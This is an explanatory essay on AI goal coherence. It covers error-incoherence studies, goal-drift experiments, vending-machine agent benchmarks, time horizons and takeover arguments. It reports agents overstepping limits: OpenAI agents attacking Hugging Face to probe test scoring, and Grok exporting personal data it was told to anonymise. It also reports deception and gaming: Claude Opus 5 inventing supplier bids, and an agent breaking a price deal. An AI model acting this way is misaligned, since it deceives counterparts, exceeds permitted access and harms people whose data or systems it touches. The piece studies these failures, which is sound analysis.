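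Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so the main results use a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Bias is the tendency to favour a particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to switch between answers. For programming tasks, the team scored each automatic check of the code as 1 if the code passed and 0 if it failed. If the code passes a check in 24 of 30 attempts, the average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 below a perfect score of 1. Bias² is therefore 0.04 and variance is 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.8.

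### The tests

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which come in several sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The main tests were:

| Test | Task | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science | At least 30 attempts per question |
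| MMLU | 5,700 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | 30 attempts per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 faults to repair in real software | 30 attempts per task |
| Model-Written Evals | Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected | 30 attempts per question |
| Synthetic optimiser | Moving step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function | 4,096 starting points |

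For GPQA and MMLU, the standard 30 attempts used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts per set. The measurements therefore include the effect of changing the examples as well as the randomness in the model's answers.

The synthetic optimiser was a simplified model of an AI pursuing a goal. A hand-written program moved downhill on a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function that curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. It took 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points. Hägele and colleagues trained small language models, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to predict the program's next step. They then let each model take 2,048 steps by itself, to see whether larger models would learn where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

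### Longer reasoning

The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the team sorted questions by the average length of the models' reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length in all the main tests. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the trend was almost the same for every model size, even though the larger models made fewer mistakes.

Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the team split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with more reasoning. Splitting attempts at programming tasks by number of actions gave a similar result. So even at the same difficulty, longer attempts were less likely to repeat the same mistake.

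This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may make more of the possible answers look plausible, in which case the pattern would come from the questions and not from the models. A model might also reason for longer because it is already confused. Whatever the cause, someone deciding whether to trust an answer can still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign.

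Hägele and colleagues suggest that variation usually builds up over many steps unless something corrects it. This can't be the full explanation, because consistent errors also build up, and can do so faster. Suppose each step adds a fixed error of 0.1 and an independent random error with a variance of 1. After one step, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 1, so error-incoherence is 0.99. After 100 steps, the fixed errors add up to 10, so bias² and variance are both 100 and error-incoherence is 0.5. For error-incoherence to keep rising, early random errors would have to affect later steps, as when a programmer misreads a fault and then rewrites the wrong file.

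### Thinking budgets and repeated attempts

Developers can also give a model a larger reasoning budget, which lets it think for longer before answering. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about longer reasoning, because that result compared attempts with the same budget, while a larger budget affects all of a model's attempts. This reduction in error-incoherence was also much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts. Hägele and colleagues think the extra budget may help models notice and correct their mistakes.

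Averaging several answers worked better. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a single answer had a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3, averaging 32 answers would reduce error-incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.09.

Averaging would help agent B, whose errors cancel out, but not agent A, which would still miss by 3. Averaging also works only when the attempts don't change the world. The water agent can calculate a valve setting 32 times and use the average, but it can't average the effects of an action like flooding a valley.

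### Do larger models make more random errors?

The hot mess theory predicts that smarter models will be less coherent, but the evidence on size is much less clear than the evidence on length. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. It rose similarly on the hardest MMLU questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

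In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM called these results mixed at best. He noted that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as the model got larger in four of the five groups of questions, and he thought the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise.

The trend was clearer in the synthetic optimiser. As models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

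RobertM objected that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. A small model that goes off course and stops far from the lowest point isn't aiming for a different point. A commenter replied that the experiment is still some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimisers. That may be true of this task, but the team trained the models only on correct steps towards the correct target. The experiment therefore can't show how often training on a real task would produce a wrong goal.

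### How accuracy affects the ratio

Error-incoherence can also rise because a model gets better. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) showed this in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, using the original study's code. A model that answered correctly eight times out of nine had the maximum error-incoherence of 1, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scored only 0.125.

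For multiple-choice questions, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. If the most common answer is correct, the two numbers are the same, so all of the error counts as variance. The next example compares two models that answer ten questions ten times each:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
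| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy on each of the other questions | 60% | 90% |
| Answers that differ from its most common one | 20 | 9 |
| Wrong answers | 70 | 19 |
| Approximate error-incoherence | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The larger model is more accurate and changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is higher because it has nearly stopped making consistent mistakes. The measure for programming tasks also rises with accuracy, since error-incoherence for a single check of the code always equals the share of attempts that pass.

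Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the study's data, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA. So the larger models were more consistent overall, even though a larger share of their errors was sometimes random.

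This criticism seems decisive against using the ratio to show that larger models behave less coherently, but it is less damaging to the finding about longer reasoning. Models are less accurate on questions that make them reason for longer, and lower accuracy would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose. Accuracy was also nearly equal when the team compared attempts at the same question.

### What the ratio leaves out

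Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large an error is or how much harm it does. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, which counts as perfectly coherent. An error's size doesn't determine its harm either. If agent D controlled the chlorine in a city's water, an error of only 0.1 might poison people.

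The ratio also doesn't show whether a model has its own goal. The study measures success at assigned tasks by comparing a model's answers with those the testers wanted. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it may only have learned something false. A capable agent may also vary its behaviour on purpose. Another commenter on RobertM's critique pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random. An agent trying to catch people stealing water might inspect the pipes at random so that the thieves can't predict where it will look.

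Varied answers may also mean that a question is unclear or that the model has no preference. In one of the study's examples, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt. The team chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data. Graham and colleagues mention other experiments in which models had to choose between saving people from one country and saving people from another. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Some of the variation in the original answers may therefore have come from forcing the model to choose.

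A member of Hägele's team replied to RobertM that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. A more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency", because the study measured only whether errors repeat across separate attempts, not how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The team member also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety, especially for superintelligence.

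The team then renamed the ratio from "incoherence", the term in a conference abstract for *The Hot Mess of AI*, to "error-incoherence", the term in the revised paper. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes "an inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and says that the result about long tasks is the most robust. But the paper's abstract still says that larger models are "more incoherent" in several settings, which is easy to misread as a claim about their behaviour as a whole.

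### When the training goal is wrong

Hägele and colleagues say their results suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They make an important exception for goals that developers do train for, but specify badly. Their paper divides bias into two parts:

bias = distance from the training goal + distance between the training goal and the intended goal

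The first part measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the behaviour its training rewards. The second measures how far the rewarded behaviour is from what the developers wanted. If developers want affordable water but reward the water agent for the litres it supplies, making the agent more capable will reduce the first part but not the second.

Suppose a weak agent's behaviour is 2 units from the training goal, the training goal is 1 unit from the intended goal in the same direction, and the variance is 4. Training then makes the agent much more capable:

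| | Weak agent | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training goal | 2 | 0.1 |
| Distance between the training goal and the intended goal | 1 | 1 |
| Bias² | 9 | 1.21 |
| Variance | 4 | 0.04 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The capable agent has a smaller error, but it makes nearly the same mistake every time. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from badly specified goals would come to account for most of the error in this way.

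The study's experiments couldn't test this because their tasks had clear targets, such as a correct answer or working code. The team believes the training goals for these tasks matched the intended ones reasonably well. But real assignments, such as running a city's water supply fairly, are much harder to specify. The study therefore gives little reason to expect random errors from a capable agent that has learned the wrong goal from its training, where the takeover model predicts consistent ones.

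### Newer models

Research on models from 2026 has measured consistency in other ways. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 short questions, 20 times each. The questions were meant to be clear and either important or easy to answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups that contradicted each other.

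The researchers used the sizes of these groups to calculate an effective number of positions. This number is 1 if a model always takes the same position, about 1.2 if one answer in 20 disagrees with the rest, and 2 if the answers are split equally between two positions. The 16 models averaged about 1.06. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

Models that researchers had trained to misbehave were much less consistent. One was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave in other ways too. Its effective number of positions was about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with bad goals, but a model that can't keep to one identity may reveal little about an AI that pursues a bad goal consistently.

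Because Graham and colleagues designed the test to detect only obvious contradictions, it doesn't show that the 16 ordinary models are consistent in general. They also turned reasoning off for most of the models that could use it, so the test can't check the finding that errors become more random as reasoning gets longer.

The results of longer tasks vary much more. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave models each programming task five times:

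| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread between attempts at the same task (standard deviation, in points) | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| Tasks with full marks at least once | 36 | 47 |
| Tasks with full marks all five times | 15 | 9 |

Astra succeeded on every attempt for 42% of the tasks it completed perfectly at least once. For Opus, the figure was only 19%. Astra would be the better choice when a single attempt has to succeed, while Opus might be better when someone can check several attempts and keep the best. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied even more, with a spread of 16.9 points, but its total score was the most stable of all the models because the variations on different tasks cancelled out. A stable benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a model is predictable on each task.

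*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found large differences between models. Across 50 repeated tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for a GPT model to 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. In a set of 87 tasks, about 22% of the variation in Sonnet's scores came from differences between attempts at the same task, and the rest came from differences between tasks. Most tasks gave nearly the same score every time, so the randomness was concentrated in a minority of them.

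These figures measure how much results vary, not what share of the error is random, so they don't replicate the study by Hägele and colleagues. They do show that newer models are still inconsistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents often failed to repeat their successes, and that models' reliability had improved more slowly than their accuracy. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order.

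The same model can make both consistent and random errors, depending on the task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined how closely repeated attempts by 11 families of models followed the approach that usually led to success. On tasks that a model always completed, it reliably followed this approach. On tasks that it always failed, it tended to take the same wrong approach, which suggests that it lacked some ability. Its approach varied most on tasks that it was able to complete but sometimes failed.

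## Do current AI agents keep to a goal through long tasks?

A model that answers single questions consistently may still stray from its goal during a long task. An agent that runs a waterworks for a month must pursue the same goal through thousands of readings, orders and complaints, all of which can become part of the text it reads before its next decision. Researchers test this by putting a goal in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and checking whether the agent's later actions still serve it. These tests measure how well an agent pursues an assigned goal, so they give evidence about its own goal only when it departs from its instructions in a consistent direction.

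Agents built on models from 2024 often strayed from their assigned goals. Newer agents mostly keep to their goals, though they may still fail to achieve them, and some can stray when given a misleading history.

### Pressure on a fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and no stock served both goals. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent read the news and its email and then traded. Some messages pushed it towards the other goal, such as a pension trustee's complaint about poor returns, but none told it outright to change its goal.

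The team scored goal drift by comparing each run under pressure with a run without it. If an agent normally put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks but only 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. After 30 quarters, agents told to reduce emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to make a profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The two most capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. The team greatly reduced drift by using a blunter prompt, with profit as the "one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore emissions.

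In a harder version, the agent had to make money first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. This tests whether an agent starts to treat a means as an end, which a perfect reasoner would prevent, according to the theory of stable goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which included 64 quarters of making money. The agents were generally worse at selling their old, polluting stocks than at choosing new ones.

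To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the agent's own past messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. This suggests that the agents were partly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

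### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted from the profit goal in 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude typically identified the right goal and then struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the longest test that also involved a planned change of goal. The other models usually invested new money correctly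 but kept the old stocks.

Misunderstanding probably explains some of this. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only after the prompt stated that the budget included the stocks the fund already held. The setting also mattered, since most of the same models recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes when the task was to order the queue in a simulated emergency room.

An agent can also keep to a goal for too long. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Someone who saw only the trades might have mistaken this for keeping to the assigned goal.

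### Drift towards a value the model already has

Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to a model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent received 12 consecutive programming requests and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. In some runs, code comments contained arguments against the rule.

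One rule required the agent to save time by skipping a security check. When comments supported the check, GPT-5 mini put it back in more and more often, and by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. It drifted far less when the rule required the check and the comments supported speed. When a rule favoured useful data over privacy, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards protecting privacy, but they hardly drifted when the rule favoured privacy. Grok drifted from privacy towards useful data and, under pressure, exported personal data that it had instructions to anonymise.

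GPT-5 mini failed at its assigned goal here, but it may not have lost track of that goal. A model trained to care about security, and reminded of it twelve times, could be acting on that training more and more confidently. The failure would then come from a conflict between the assigned goal and something closer to a goal of the model's own. The experiment can't establish whether this happened, because it covers only three pairs of values and its rules were somewhat contrived to force a choice.

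### Building games for hours

Tests with no deliberate pressure give a better idea of ordinary work. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, asked agents to build browser games from an empty folder, given only a written specification and some reference images. There were 108 tasks, and a typical build took several hours and about a thousand calls to the model. The team sampled actions from each quarter of a build and had another language model judge whether they still served the task:

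| Model | Actions that still served the task | Score for working features, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 59.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 64.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.1% | 59.8 |

The agents nearly always worked on the right game, but even the best one missed more than a third of the marks for working features. Kimi K3's few lapses on the largest tasks came mostly in the first quarter of a build, whereas gradual drift would produce more of them later. Many of its violations were of instructions about how to work. For example, it started writing code when asked only for a plan.

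An agent can remember what it is building and still not find out whether the result is any good. Players often preferred games that agents had tested by running them. Kimi K3 spent nearly two thirds of its debugging on checks that never displayed the game. It matched Astra's score for working features, but its expected win rate with human players was about 26%, against Astra's 69%.

Whether an agent has kept its goal is partly a matter of interpretation. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the game. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no general criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that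 compaction, which compresses an agent's history to save space, can silently erase parts of it. Bai and colleagues' agents went through several compactions per build without losing their goal, though a game's specification may be easier to preserve than one inconvenient rule among hundreds.

### Running a vending machine

A business gives an agent more ways to go wrong, because an early mistake affects its stock and money for weeks. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave agents a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agents had to find suppliers by email, order products, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. None of these jobs is hard. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and each model had five runs. One person also tried the task for five hours:

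| | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, but in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It also wrongly assumed that ten days without sales meant failure. It announced that it was closing the business, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to contact the FBI.

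Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when an agent's working memory filled up. The Sonnet run suggests another explanation, which doesn't require the agent to have forgotten that it was supposed to make money. The agent started with a small false belief about a delivery, and each message it wrote about the emergency gave it more reason to treat the emergency as real.

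Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later made it longer and harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version covers a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. *AutoVend* (2026) also describes an Arena in which several agents compete, each with one machine.

In a simulated vending competition reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed and could email one another. The agents kept to the goal of making money for a whole simulated year, but what they were willing to do for it was a problem. Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented bids from suppliers during the run. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6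 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Progress between versions has been uneven. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) rated Opus 4.8 much worse at the task than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but better behaved than several recent Claude models. Its lower profits may partly reflect this better conduct. If so, the score would understate how well the model kept to everything its developers wanted.

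### Shops with real customers

In the first Vending-Bench, a formula decided how much customers bought. Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, had real customers who could argue with the AI. Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It briefly claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie.

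Anthropic's second phase used newer Claude models, better business software and another agent as manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although customers could still persuade the agents to consider bad deals. Futurism reports on a trial in a newspaper's office where one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as chief executive, with a starting balance of $1,000. They ended in financial ruin after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

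These shops resemble Arike and colleagues' investment fund more than the simulated vending machine, because much of the difficulty came from people who wanted something other than the assigned goal. A record profit in a simulation is therefore fairly weak evidence of how an agent would cope in an office where many journalists ask it for free things. It would be useful to test a model such as Opus 5 in the same office.

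### Errors that breed errors

Copying past behaviour is harmful when that behaviour was wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so only the repetition could make it hard.

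Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. An agent with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. The models did worse than this because they became less accurate as they went on.

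To see why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with their own, choosing how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Larger models performed better with a long, correct history, but they were no better at ignoring a bad one. This is direct evidence that one early mistake can affect many later steps, which the research on error-incoherence could only suggest.

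Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when every previous answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer to their old answers in their reasoning. Deleting the old answers also helped models that didn't reason.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The longest list of words that GPT-5 could add up with at least 80% accuracy had 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models without any written reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3, couldn't manage more than six. These models are from 2025, so current ones can probably handle longer lists.

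The remedy may not fully apply to goals. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, some reasoning models named the right goal but still managed the fund badly after taking over from a poor predecessor. An agent can redo a sum from scratch, but when it takes over a portfolio, it also inherits the stocks. In real work, unlike in this test, an agent can often go back and correct a mistake, as the best agents do when they run their games and repair what is broken.

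### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Reasoning for longer can also introduce mistakes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks on which models from 2025 became less accurate as they reasoned more. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. For example, a model might be told that someone has an apple and an orange, with a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, and asked how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but a model that reasons for long enough may try to use the 61% in its calculation.

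Claude models were increasingly distracted by irrelevant details. OpenAI's reasoning models ignored the details better but were too quick to treat a question as a famous problem it resembled. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some gave less weight to hours of study, which mattered most, and more weight to plausible but misleading factors. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

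The team chose tasks that would expose the problem, and larger reasoning budgets did improve accuracy on Hägele and colleagues' science questions, so these results don't show that reasoning is harmful in general. But a long-running agent is at risk because its surroundings resemble the first kind of task. The water agent receives hundreds of facts a day that are unrelated to the pumps, and given unlimited time to think, it may connect some of them to the pumps anyway.

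### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of how an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, with length measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. The model assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would therefore complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

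METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the same relationship with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. If H is the 50% horizon, the constant-failure-rate model gives the chance of completing a task of length t as:

(1/2)^(t ÷ H)

Setting this to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

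t = H × (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5) ≈ 0.32 × H

The ratio should be the same for every model, however good it is. Sinha and colleagues derived an equivalent formula for steps, on the assumption that accuracy is constant and any error is fatal. METR's figures can be set beside the prediction. Those for Opus 4.5 are its first estimates, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and those for Claude Mythos Preview date from May 2026:

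| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At most 0.19 |

Both ratios are well below 0.32. If Mythos Preview failed at a constant rate, its 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes, two hours longer than METR found. The model fails more often on medium-length tasks than its success on long tasks would suggest.

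One possible reason is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Another is that some tasks suit the agent better than others, which can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant on each kind of task. Suppose the agent's chance of success halves every 4 hours on half of all tasks and every 64 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 12.1 hours and its 80% horizon is about 2.7 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The second reason seems more likely, because Sinha and colleagues saw accuracy fall during a task when models didn't reason, and other studies have found that models fail some tasks every time.

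The figures are also rough. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, since Mythos Preview can do too many of the hardest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, and quotes a METR researcher who calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

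In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that nobody has shown how these models do at 95% or 99%. By Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is only about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would complete 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes. For work such as keeping a city's water safe, the 99% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon. The true 99% horizon could be even shorter than 14 minutes, because the measured ratios at 80% are lower than Ord's model predicts.

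### How fast are agents improving?

Time horizons have nevertheless grown very quickly. By Lee's account of METR's estimates, GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes in 2023, and o1 could complete tasks of 40 minutes at the end of 2024. GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months later. The formula from Sinha and colleagues helps explain how small gains in accuracy per step can produce this growth. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693.

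The pace may have increased since. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a November 2026 report in which METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and acknowledged that an index of tasks that are easy to check might exaggerate the improvement.

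That caveat applies to time horizons too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, no other agents get in the way, and few tasks limit the agent's resources or punish mistakes severely. The vending tests and Project Vend had most of the complications that METR's tasks lack. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the tasks agents can do reliably in real research are much shorter than these benchmarks suggest, and that from June to October their 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

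METR has also compared how agents and people perform as spending rises. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run. People had needed about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Agents gave better value than people only below a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. More time and money still help people more than agents, at least on a problem that experts have already worked on for two years.

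### Persistence that nobody asked for

The strongest evidence that agents can keep to a goal comes from an unauthorised attack in July 2026. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a security test jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored.

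The agents failed at their assigned task in that they went far beyond what OpenAI had permitted, but they didn't lose track of what they were doing, as the agent that wrote to the FBI did. Hundreds of them kept working in the same direction because of an interest in the scoring, similar to what was seen in the wireheading experiments.

It is less clear that any one agent had a lasting goal of its own. The agents exchanged messages, so each could read what the others were trying to do. Menon and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another agent's aim just by reading that agent's history, and in their experiment this made agents abandon the assigned goal. The same tendency could keep a shared aim going in a group whose members read one another's messages, even after any single agent would have dropped it.

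## Would these failures make an advanced AI less dangerous?

An AI that forgets its goal halfway through a month's work seems unlikely to take over the world. This suggests an argument for optimism:

1. To take over, an AI would have to pursue one goal through many steps while people tried to stop it.
2. An AI that can't choose between actions, can't learn safely or keeps changing its goal couldn't do this.
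3. Advanced AIs will have at least one of these failures.
4. Therefore, advanced AIs won't take over.

The first two steps are plausible, but the third has little support. Most of the theorems behind it concern ideal agents that nobody can build, and newer language-model agents stray from their goals less than those from 2024. The conclusion also applies only to takeover. Hägele and colleagues suggest that inconsistent AIs may cause something like industrial accidents, which can also kill people.

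### Harm depends on what the AI controls

The waterworks might use two AIs. The first has a harmful goal and pursues it with perfect consistency, but it can only write reports, which engineers check. The second has no harmful goal, but it sets the chlorine dose 1,000 times a day and makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 decisions. The second AI will endanger the city about once every 100 days, while the first may never do so.

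Turchin and Denkenberger apply similar reasoning to computer viruses that contain some AI. Such a virus might be good only at finding security flaws and writing convincing emails. The harm it did would depend on how many machines it infected and what those machines could do. If it reached the control systems of nuclear weapons, a few machines would be enough to do great harm.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people's power comes mostly from their access to society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. So an AI somewhat smarter than any human might achieve little by itself. But an unreliable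 AI could do great harm if people gave it control of things that society had already built.

People can also supply the persistence that an AI lacks. A terrorist group could restart an erratic agent whenever it lost track of the plan, and keep only its useful work. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne), a philosophical analysis of how humanity might survive advanced AI, treats misuse by terrorists as one of the most obvious routes to disaster. It adds that AIs might not need to be superintelligent to cause a disaster if there were enough of them. Millions of AIs with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could end up in a destructive conflict with humans. Each AI might be no more consistent than a person, but inconsistency hasn't stopped people from fighting very long wars.

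An erratic AI is still less likely to hold on to power permanently. Most accidents leave survivors who can switch the system off and repair the damage.

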